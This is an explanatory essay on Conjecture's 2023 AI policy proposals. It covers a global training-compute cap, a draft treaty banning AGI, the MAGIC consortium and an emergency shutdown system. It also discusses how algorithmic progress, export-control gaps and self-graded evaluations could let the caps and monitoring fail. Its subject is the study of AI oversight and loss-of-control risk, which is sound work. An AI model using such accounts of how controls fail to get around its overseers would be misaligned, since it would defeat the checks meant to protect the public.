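# Conjecture's AI policy agenda: global compute caps and an AGI moratorium

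## What was Conjecture's policy agenda?

In 2023 Conjecture, a small AI safety company in London, began urging governments to end the private development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Its staff proposed a worldwide legal limit on the computation used to train any AI system, and a single multinational institution that would alone be allowed to exceed it. They feared that a developer that built AGI, or superintelligence (AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains), might lose control of it, which could cause human extinction.

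Both definitions follow the draft treaty that Miotti (2023) offered to governments in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. They are loose, and the company's own writers, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), conceded in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that AGI has no unified definition. This makes a ban on AGI awkward to propose, and the proposals rely heavily on computation, which officials can measure.

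### Conjecture, Leahy and Miotti

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture and announced it in April 2022. Leahy, the chief executive, had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a research community that built some of the first open-source large language models (systems trained to predict and produce text). At its launch, Conjecture (2022) described itself as an alignment company (alignment is the problem of making AI systems' goals match people's). It said it had chosen to be a for-profit firm with products so that it could raise money quickly. Its investors included the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried. The founders, who later called for a ban on scaling, said at the launch that they believed the "scaling hypothesis", roughly the view that existing methods will keep producing more capable systems as developers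 apply more computation and data.

Conjecture also had a commercial interest in limiting large training runs. By February 2024 the company had 20 staff, and Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, described its main line of work as "cognitive emulation", in which engineers break a task into small human-like steps and build a hybrid of language model and ordinary software that performs each step reliably. Conjecture was already developing this for business customers. Hausenloy and colleagues listed cognitive emulation among the safer designs that their proposed institution might pursue, but admitted that such designs could not compete with conventional systems given more computation. A limit on large training runs would therefore have held back the rivals of Conjecture's product, though the argument for the limit may still be right.

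Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture and wrote or co-wrote its main policy papers. In a later online reply to critics, Miotti said the public side of this work in 2023 included a TIME article calling for international coordination and an address by Leahy to the House of Lords in September.

In 2023, Conjecture shared its leading people with a new campaign group, ControlAI. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the group's formation to October 2023, just before the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The group's website named nobody at first. Within weeks it became public that Leahy was among those responsible, and the site identified Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as the campaign's director. Some AI safety researchers objected that the group had not disclosed these ties at the outset. ControlAI is now a nonprofit. Miotti is its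 chief executive, and Leahy, who ran Conjecture until 2026, is now its US executive director.

### Training compute and why it mattered

A modern AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model data, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point.

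Engineers usually estimate a language model's training compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^12, or roughly 10^24 FLOP. Conjecture's writers later wanted the ban to begin at this level.

Larger runs had produced more capable models because a model with more parameters can represent more of the patterns in its data, and more data gives it more patterns to learn. Developers found that prediction error fell quite regularly as compute rose, and they called these regularities scaling laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that capabilities tend to rise with training compute. It also cites other researchers' caution that scaling laws summarise past observations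 and do not guarantee that the trend will continue, which weakens compute as a measure of risk. Algorithmic progress weakens it further, because improved methods achieve the same capability with less compute. Hausenloy and colleagues accepted this and expected to lower any limit over time.

### The argument for a halt

Miotti (2025) makes the fullest version of the case in *Taking control*, a paper written for the Bletchley summit that first appeared in October 2023 and now carries a later date. The paper starts from the claim that extinction risk comes mainly from scaling, which Miotti defined as building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. Most applied AI, such as software for detecting cancer or trading shares, doesn't involve scaling, so a halt could exempt it.

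Miotti supported part of this claim with test results for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 88th on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. These scores show that general systems were improving and had reached human level on some hard tests, but not that a further increase in scale would endanger humanity. For that, Miotti relied on expert opinion. Leading researchers and the heads of the three main AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10–25%. These people knew the technology well and had little commercial reason to alarm their customers, so their worry is some evidence of danger. But a number like Amodei's is a personal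 judgement, not a calculation others could check, and the experts' judgements are hardly independent because they read and talk to one another.

The next claim is that nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its makers. The evidence for this one was better. Hausenloy and colleagues noted that developers do not understand the internal computations of current models, and that some capabilities were discovered only after millions of people were using them. Miotti added that Anthropic had published a plan for handling increasingly dangerous models while admitting it did not know what safeguards the more advanced ones would require. A company's admission of a gap in its own plan is stronger evidence than an outsider's complaint. Leahy wrote more bluntly in 2024 that no one had any solution to alignment yet. Not knowing how to control a future system does not establish that it would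 try to harm anyone, but it does mean that a developer could not promise it wouldn't.

Miotti argued that companies would not simply stop and wait because they were racing each other. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later led the UK government's AI taskforce, had described in the Financial Times a "race to God-like AI" in which firms recognised the danger and continued anyway. This is also testimony, but some of the voluntary safety policies available in 2023 support it, because they allowed a company to set aside its own limits if it judged a competitor to be dangerous enough. A company would need such a clause only if it expected competition to make its limits hard to keep.

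Finally, Miotti argued that governments could still intervene, because the largest training runs required huge quantities of specialised chips in a few data centres. Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute, that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model. Inspectors can find and count chips, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already tracked the size of their customers' jobs for billing and other routine purposes.

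It was also the part most likely to stop being true. The same paper predicted that more actors would gain access as investment grew and chips became cheaper. Miotti gave this as a reason to act quickly, while frontier systems were impressive enough to make politicians pay attention, could not yet cause extinction, and came from only a few firms. But the small number of developers shows only that governments could police a halt within their own borders, not that rival governments would agree to one. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set political feasibility aside.

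If all four claims hold, waiting for clear proof of danger is a bad plan, because the proof might arrive with the catastrophe. The agenda therefore shifts the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that the risk is acceptable before they could proceed.

### The July 2023 recommendations to the UK taskforce

Conjecture first turned this reasoning into detailed policy in its advice to the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the body had an initial £100 million, a brief to do safety research before the summit, and a chair who reported directly to the prime minister. Hogarth, the chair, was a sympathetic reader and, according to the website of the venture capital firm Plural, an investor in Conjecture. On his appointment in June 2023,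 he agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The government did not name the companies, but the description fits Conjecture.

Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, published on 21 July 2023, covered public communication, diplomacy and regulation. For public communication, it proposed that taskforce experts brief members of parliament and that a public dashboard, modelled on the UK's COVID-19 site, track AI progress. The taskforce would also use a voluntary questionnaire to ask each leading company how likely it thought its AI was to cause human extinction, when it expected powerful autonomous systems, and what its safety plans were. If a company declined to answer, the taskforce would leave its entry blank or fill in a best guess from public information.

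In diplomacy, Conjecture wanted Britain to lead the creation of a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. Research on powerful autonomous systems would move from private firms to one highly secure facility with multinational backing. Conjecture took the idea from Hogarth's proposal for an "Island" and developed it that autumn into MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium.

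The regulatory proposals covered training runs from planning to completion. To operate in the UK, a company would have to register any run above a certain size before starting it. Officials would audit the company's development procedures and its plans for future runs, and the project would undergo a risk assessment in advance. During the run, the taskforce would monitor it using information from the developer and the cloud provider. Evaluators would test checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive stages of training), and training would continue only if the model passed.

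Conjecture insisted that the taskforce have the power to halt a training run, because a ban on release alone would still leave the developer with a finished model. Staff could leak it or use it internally, the company could deploy it in another country, or an adversary could steal it. Conjecture described this power inconsistently, saying in one place that the taskforce would commit to "terminating" runs that fail and in another that it would have a much weaker statutory ability to "request" a halt. Either version would have required new law, since the government had set up the taskforce to do research and had not announced any power for it to stop a company's work.

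The scheme also included two compute limits. Runs at or above a lower "Frontier Threshold" would face mandatory reporting, closer monitoring and regular audits. Runs at or above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. The government could relax this ban if developers produced credible plans for predicting and controlling what their systems could do, and it could lower both limits as algorithms improved. Existing regulators would handle everything below the Frontier Threshold. Conjecture gave no FLOP figures for either limit in July; those came in the autumn, when the draft treaty recast the two tiers as a danger threshold and a moratorium threshold.

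Conjecture proposed a flat prohibition in addition to this testing because it did not trust the tests. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities mostly by prompting a model in many different ways, and they learn only about the capabilities their prompts draw out, so failing to find a capability does not show that the model lacks it. Conjecture overstated the point slightly by applying it to positive results as well, since a test that elicits a capability shows that the model has it.

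A clean result is also some evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and the evidence is stronger when the tests are better. Suppose evaluators think a model is 50% likely to have the skill. A clean result lowers that probability to about 17% if their tests would catch the skill 80% of the time, but only to about 44% if they would catch it 20% of the time. Conjecture's real complaint was that evaluators had no way of knowing how likely their tests were to catch such a skill.

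Later opinion has mostly supported Conjecture on this point. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, the taskforce's successor, as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also report that the researcher Righetti partly disagrees, arguing that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. This argument is fair for easy tests of known dangers, but it is less reassuring about dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

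### The papers that followed

- 13 October 2023: *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, in which Hausenloy and colleagues described the institution that would hold a monopoly on advanced AI.
- October 2023: *Taking control*, the recommendations by Miotti for the Bletchley summit, which joined MAGIC and the compute cap to a demand for affirmative evidence of safety.
- November 2023: the draft treaty by Miotti, a version of which *Taking control* had already cited.
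- 15 February 2024: the two-year review of Conjecture by Leahy, a company statement on controllable AI and not a policy paper.

The current online versions of the treaty and *Taking control* name Miotti as sole author. In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues credited both documents to Miotti and Akash Wasil.

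## How would the global compute cap have worked, and would it have lasted?

The November 2023 draft of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence has thirteen articles and is structured like an arms control treaty. Its compute rules don't apply to AI systems trained with less than 10^21 FLOP, the danger threshold. For systems between that and the moratorium threshold of 10^24 FLOP, governments would have to regulate anyone who developed or used them, for example by requiring information security, outside audits and advance predictions of dangerous capabilities. Above 10^24 FLOP, governments would have to ban development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, by armed forces as well as civilians. These figures quantify the Frontier and Horizon thresholds from July.

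A separate clause bans AGI and superintelligence regardless of training compute, in case someone builds AGI with less compute than the cap allows. This clause addresses the drafters' fears more directly than the cap does. But GPT-4's exam scores arguably already met the treaty's loose definition of AGI. Inspectors could also test for AGI only after a system existed, whereas developers know how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so in practice enforcement would have relied mostly on the cap.

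To make the cap enforceable, states would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips. The drafters wanted a procedure thorough enough to verify declared sites and uncover secret ones, but they didn't say how large a concentration had to be before states must report it. They asked states only to negotiate in good faith about inspections by outsiders. Suspected violations would go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both hold vetoes.

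The treaty would have entered into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43 ratifications. This low threshold would have let the United States and China, or Britain and one ally, start without waiting for others. But two countries with no large data centres could also have brought the treaty into force without binding any country that had them. Any party could have left on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

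The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold. The treaty has no voting rule for changing the threshold. An international agency would eventually take over the reviews, but the treaty only commits states to negotiate about creating one.

### What the thresholds would have caught

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2 in 2019, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 in 2020 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. OpenAI did not publish a figure for GPT-4. By these estimates, GPT-2 would fall just inside the regulated tier, GPT-3 would use about a third of the permitted maximum, and GPT-4 would use about 20 times the maximum. In *Taking control*, Miotti described 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT. That description fits GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, better than it fits GPT-4.

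Miotti also wrote that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP. This is right if one counts projects. Even by mid-2025, only 50 to 100 models had exceeded that level, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But the claim is much less convincing as a description of the AI people use, because those models include the leading general-purpose chatbots.

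The regulated tier would have covered much smaller models than the word "danger" suggests. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. At that rate a single H100, which cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, crosses the danger threshold in about 12 days. Many university laboratories could do that. Because the treaty regulates use as well as development, it would also have covered a firm that answered customers' emails with a model the size of GPT-3.

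The burden on developers would have depended on which document was followed. The treaty calls for "appropriate regulations and safeguards". *Taking control* calls for developers in the same tier to provide affirmative evidence of safety, but says that experts do not yet know how to supply it. A regulator who applied that requirement literally would have had to refuse every application, so the ban would in effect have begun at 10^21 FLOP.

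### Two drafting problems

Computers do arithmetic faster, but less precisely, on numbers stored in fewer bits. The treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do much of the arithmetic in large training runs at 16 bits and some at 8. Read literally, this definition would let a laboratory perform 10^25 operations at 16 bits and report almost no FLOP. A sympathetic court would presumably convert lower-precision operations into 32-bit equivalents, but the treaty gives no conversion rate.

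Scher and colleagues fixed this in 2025. They count either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the raw total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. If operations are converted in proportion to their number of bits, 10^24 8-bit operations equal only 5 × 10^23 16-bit operations, so the raw total applies and the developer gains nothing by using the shorter format. A developer who used 32 bits would count each operation twice.

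The other problem is that the ban on "possession and use" has no exception for models that already existed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight months before the draft appeared. Every state that joined would have had to make companies withdraw it and, strictly, delete it. Perhaps the drafters intended this, but *Taking control* presents the cap as a limit on developing systems, and a government would want to know before signing whether it also had to shut down existing ones. The ban would also have been nearly impossible to enforce for models that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues accepted that they could not stop people from running such models and decided to limit further training of them instead.

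### Too high or too low?

A compute cap that is too high permits dangerous training runs, and one that is too low blocks harmless ones. Miotti's *Taking control* reverses this, warning that AGI could emerge outside MAGIC if the threshold is too low and that some safe development would be delayed if it is too high. A reader who followed this explanation would raise the cap to be safe. The paper repeats the claim about low thresholds a paragraph later.

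Miotti's reasoning was that if a cap set too high risks extinction and one set too low causes a delay, a cautious government should prefer a cap that is probably too low. This supports a low cap, but not 10^24 FLOP in particular. Miotti cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extrapolated in 1998 that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. Processing power is a speed and the cap limits a total, so Moravec's estimate cannot favour 10^24 FLOP over 10^23 or 10^25. Miotti also cited exam scores and forecasts of short timelines, which are reasons to stop near the level of 2023's models, but GPT-4 was already well above the proposed cap.

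### Algorithmic progress

The main objection to any compute cap is algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured its pace. They combined results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then fitted the equation

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training FLOP, k the benefit of extra compute and b the quality of the methods. To estimate k they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

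Sixfold annual improvement compounds to 216-fold over three years. A developer who stayed at 10^24 FLOP could then build a model that would have taken 2.16 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. To hold capability constant, governments would have to divide the cap by 216, to about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The treaty appeared three years ago. If it had taken effect immediately and held capability constant, the cap would now be a little over twice the compute of GPT-2, and a single H100 could exceed it in under two months.

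The calculation assumes, first, that the sixfold rate is right. Ho and colleagues call it highly uncertain, and their results across three families of Meta's models ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the older estimate of threefold a year.

It also assumes that a better method helps small training runs as much as large ones. Ho and colleagues openly make this assumption because they lacked the data to test it. It matters here because a falling cap pushes developers towards smaller runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help little at low compute and much more at high compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019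 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP. They found a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency from better models and a 12-fold gain from better data. If the two gains multiply, that is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their runs were tiny and their tests easy, so this is weak evidence about the frontier, but it suggests that the figure of 216 overstates how far the cap would have to fall.

The results in the table depend heavily on the rate. The twentyfold row uses the estimate from Meta's Llama 3.1 models, an estimate that Ho and colleagues themselves distrust.

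| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years | Cap that holds capability constant after three years | Time until the cap falls to 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | about 7 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 11 years |
| 3-fold | 27 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 216 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3.9 years |
| 20-fold | 8,000 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.3 years |

All four rows assume research would continue at its old pace under a cap. But it might well slow down, because companies forbidden to train large models would have less reason to pay for better ways to train them.

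Evidence from Anthropic supports the objection. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published data on its training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories pace themselves by how well their models predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with less than 10^26 FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Kaplan also said algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research,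 because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all consume it.

The disclosure is a problem for laws in California and New York that use 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models. It matters less for a cap of 10^24, because a run well under 10^26 can still be dozens of times over the cap. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, took the disclosure as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" models need not include the strongest ones, and guessed that a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP with the newest methods. If that is right, the cap would be holding back the present frontier even if nobody had ever lowered it. But a fixed cap delays a given capability by only a few years. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability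 that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^24 after about two and a half years, and if it improves threefold, after a little over four.

### Would governments have lowered it?

Conjecture's writers planned to lower the cap as methods improved, and *Taking control* gives that job to MAGIC. Arithmetically, lowering the cap would be enough to offset the improvements. But if the cap were reviewed once a year and methods improved sixfold in that time, governments would also have to set it each year at one-sixth of the level they then considered safe, so that it was still low enough just before the next review.

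Each reduction in the cap would make the treaty harder to run. The cap was supposed to be enforceable because so few actors could exceed it, but that would stop being true as it fell towards what one chip can do. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together with sixfold annual algorithmic progress, that makes a given capability about 475 times cheaper after three years. Each reduction would also bring new groups under the ban, first small companies and then universities, and they could lobby their governments against it.

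The ban on possession makes the cap even harder to lower, because it applies to any system above the moratorium threshold, even if the threshold changes. A conference that lowered the cap to 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP would outlaw GPT-3, along with every other model that developers had lawfully trained between the old limit and the new one. Governments would be reluctant to vote for that, even if the treaty required them to.

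### The overhang objection

Critics of a pause also argue that it would create an "overhang", because chips and algorithmic improvements would accumulate while the cap held. When the cap ended, developers could use them all at once, and society would face a far more capable system without having had intermediate ones to learn from.

The leap could be large. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues used for 16 chips, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^26 in about 12 days. If algorithms had improved 216-fold during the pause, the 12-day run would match a run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP using the methods available when the pause began.

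Supporters of a cap can reply that governments could lift it in stages, for example by raising it tenfold and studying the resulting systems before deciding whether to go on. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they could not use them for large training runs. And without a cap, developers would reach the same capabilities sooner, with less time for safety research beforehand. These are good replies if governments end the pause deliberately, but they are much weaker if it collapses. The draft treaty was rather vulnerable to collapse, because a state could legally accumulate chips and algorithms for years, give six months' notice and then start training.

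Scher and colleagues discuss a closely related problem, breakout time, which is how long a state that defied the agreement would need to build superintelligence. They estimate that if governments dismantled the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing models, and it relies on inspection and the threat of enforcement to deter states from rushing to build superintelligence. This leaves the hardware overhang largely in place, though the proposal does try to prevent an algorithmic overhang.

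### The 2025 agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted is the closest successor to the Conjecture treaty, and its differences mostly address the problems above. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same figure as in 2023, and further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that predate it. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check the code, while an international technical body could examine the data and order a pause. Smaller runs would have no oversight, so the threshold for exemption is ten times higher than in Conjecture's draft. The technical body could also make exceptions for self-driving cars, medicine and other uses it judged safe.

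Keeping the cap at 10^24 FLOP for two years in effect loosened it. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a cap equivalent to the 2023 one would have been about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used only 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which Scher and colleagues rank near the state of the art as of August 2025. The same cap went from about a twentieth of the leading model's compute in 2023 to about a third of a near-leading model's in 2025.

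The cap would at least have been easier to change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could alter a threshold immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change after that would require the consent of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. Either country could block it, but this procedure is much clearer than an annual conference with no voting rule.

Conjecture's draft asks states to report "large concentrations" of hardware, while the 2025 text sets the threshold at 16 H100s or the equivalent, worth about $500,000. Within 120 days, states would have to move every larger cluster into declared and monitored facilities and submit a register of the chips, which they would update every 90 days. They would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips and destroy old ones only under supervision. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a hidden cluster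 of that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If training became six times more efficient each year, then after three years the same 16 chips could match the original capability in three and a half days.

For that reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Their 2025 agreement would ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, and would allow monitored training runs to use only methods on an approved list. Conjecture's treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" in its first article, but none of its prohibitions use the term. Scher and colleagues argue that even at the threefold yearly rate they assume, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and no government could acceptably monitor those. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold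 by itself, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that officials could abuse the powers it requires. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to enforce the ban, and are reassured that few people can do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. That is still a lot of people to watch, and an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a more tangible target. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a government could limit the total that a company uses for experiments. Neither draft sets such a limit, and a laboratory that obeyed a cap on single runs could still carry out thousands of small ones.

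## What was MAGIC, and who would have controlled it?

MAGIC, the proposed multinational consortium, would be the one exception to the compute cap. In October 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues described it as exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Member states would support it jointly, ban everyone else from doing the same work and share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, so they don't explain how to get governments to create it.

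### Enforcing the monopoly

Each member government would order cloud companies to block any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and members would check one another's compliance. Hausenloy and colleagues thought governments could rely on the companies' existing records instead of building a new domestic monitoring system. But some cloud companies, including Google, also train leading models, so they would be policing themselves.

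The longer-term plan was to control chips. In 2023 most commercial buyers could purchase advanced AI chips, and nobody tracked where the chips went. Members would create a "chip directory" and refuse to export AI chips, their designs or the machines that make them to any state that stayed outside MAGIC or broke its rules. In *Taking control*, Miotti also proposed sanctions against states that refused to join and access to technical expertise for members.

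Export controls put pressure only on states that need foreign chips. The essay *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, which proposes a successor to MAGIC, predicts that this pressure on China will weaken as Chinese firms make more of their own chips. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested that the United States and China might champion MAGIC together. If China declined, the world's second AI power would be outside the ban, and export controls would put less and less pressure on it.

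### The research programme

MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and look for designs that people could interpret and whose abilities had clear limits. They would first try to build a system no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make their models more capable. If they could not show that a model was safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

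Elsewhere the paper proposes that MAGIC start with narrow scientific systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and turn to general-purpose AI later. The two starting points are compatible, and the narrow work would help diplomatically. Medical discoveries cost almost nothing to copy, so MAGIC could share them with its members long before it had a safe general system to offer.

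Safety research could also be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller opaque model, anyone who obtained the method could apply it to a large model and get something far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore wanted MAGIC to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. They don't mention that such a leak would also weaken the compute cap.

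MAGIC would keep its computers off the internet and divide its scientists into compartments to prevent leaks. Staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. Non-compete clauses would stop them from joining similar projects after they left. The paper suggests putting MAGIC in a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

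### The emergency shutdown system

Miotti's *Taking control* also made MAGIC responsible for a system to halt AI development in an emergency. Officials would detect danger by monitoring large data centres, auditing laboratories and protecting whistleblowers. An alarm would alert MAGIC and the relevant governments. Regulators would then use a "kill switch" to stop a training run or withdraw a model from the public. In practice this meant telling the developer or its compute provider to stop.

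Governments would practise this every few months. In Miotti's example, officials pretend that a new way of prompting ChatGPT lets users commit serious cyberattacks. They contact OpenAI and actually take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Such drills would show how long a shutdown takes and what slows it down.

The system was probably the most practical part of the agenda, because one country could build it without waiting for a treaty. It would work only on models that companies keep on servers they control. Once MAGIC had its monopoly, it would be conducting the world's most dangerous training runs itself. Miotti wrote that world leaders could use the system, but did not specify which of them could use it against MAGIC.

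### CERN, the Manhattan Project and the Montreal Protocol

Hausenloy and colleagues compared MAGIC's exclusivity to that of CERN, which controls access to the Large Hadron Collider. CERN shows that countries can share the cost of a laboratory few would build alone and run it together for decades, but not that they can forbid competitors. No treaty stops a country from building a collider, and the United States ran a rival one, the Tevatron, until 2011. CERN is also unusually open, and the source the paper cites for its exclusivity is a CERN news item about releasing data to the public.

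They cited the Manhattan Project as their precedent for secrecy, saying that the US military hid its nature from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The government actually announced the bomb in August 1945. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. A government can evidently hide a huge project from its own public, but MAGIC would have had to hide its work from foreign intelligence services.

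The Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most encouraging of the three. Every country ratified it, which shows that states can agree to give up a profitable technology. But manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that they had little evidence for safer kinds of AI. A country that cheated on the protocol would also have gained much less than one that secretly built AGI. The substitute that the paper praises, a family of gases called HFCs, turned out to warm the climate strongly, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase it down.

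Arms control is a closer but less comforting parallel. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* cites the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme employing about 40,000 people. Western intelligence agencies underestimated the programme's size tenfold until defectors revealed it.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers Intelsat as a precedent. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that people would use AGI mainly for commerce, which makes both CERN and the Manhattan Project imperfect models. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global satellite network. They negotiated it in two years, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The United States began with 60.1% of the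 votes, but important decisions also needed another 12.5% from other members. Intelsat is good evidence that governments can jointly run a valuable commercial technology, but not that they can hold one back, because its members wanted satellites in orbit as soon as possible.

### The case against a monopoly

A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps*, an online discussion of the draft treaty, used the reasoning behind the cap against MAGIC. The commenter argued that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, it makes no difference who builds it. Countries will want to exceed the cap if it is low enough to be harmless, and if it is high enough to mark real danger, exceeding it is dangerous for MAGIC too. The best reply is that risk depends partly on how people build a system. A laboratory without competitors can take small steps and stop after a bad result, which is hard for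 companies in a race. This answer is fair only if MAGIC has a demanding standard of proof and keeps to it.

The papers don't define that standard. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted systems to be "provably safe", and Miotti wanted "compelling affirmative evidence". Miotti gave some examples, such as showing that breaking a model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000, and pointed to nuclear regulators, who set numerical limits on risk. The American goal, set in 1986, is that a nuclear power plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying of cancer. (Miotti misdescribed it as a 0.1% chance of increasing their risk.) Engineers can estimate this because they know roughly how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has such figures for AGI.

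Miotti answered that MAGIC could develop the necessary evaluations itself. It would then be designing and grading evaluations of its own work, and its staff would have good career reasons to want a pass. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) offers a partial remedy. One team would manage the risks, a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, and specialised auditors would examine the risk managers' work. This would help, but both teams and the auditors would still work for the project.

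A related problem is that the draft treaty does not expressly exempt the international agency Miotti foresaw from its ban on systems above the cap or its separate ban on AGI. The agency would study highly powerful AI and could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build AGI and superintelligence. Read literally, however, the treaty would oblige the host country to stop the agency from working even on GPT-4, which was already above the cap. The agency would have to prove that it could build AGI safely without building anything close to it. Governments could write an exemption into the later agreement creating the agency, and perhaps the drafters expected them to.

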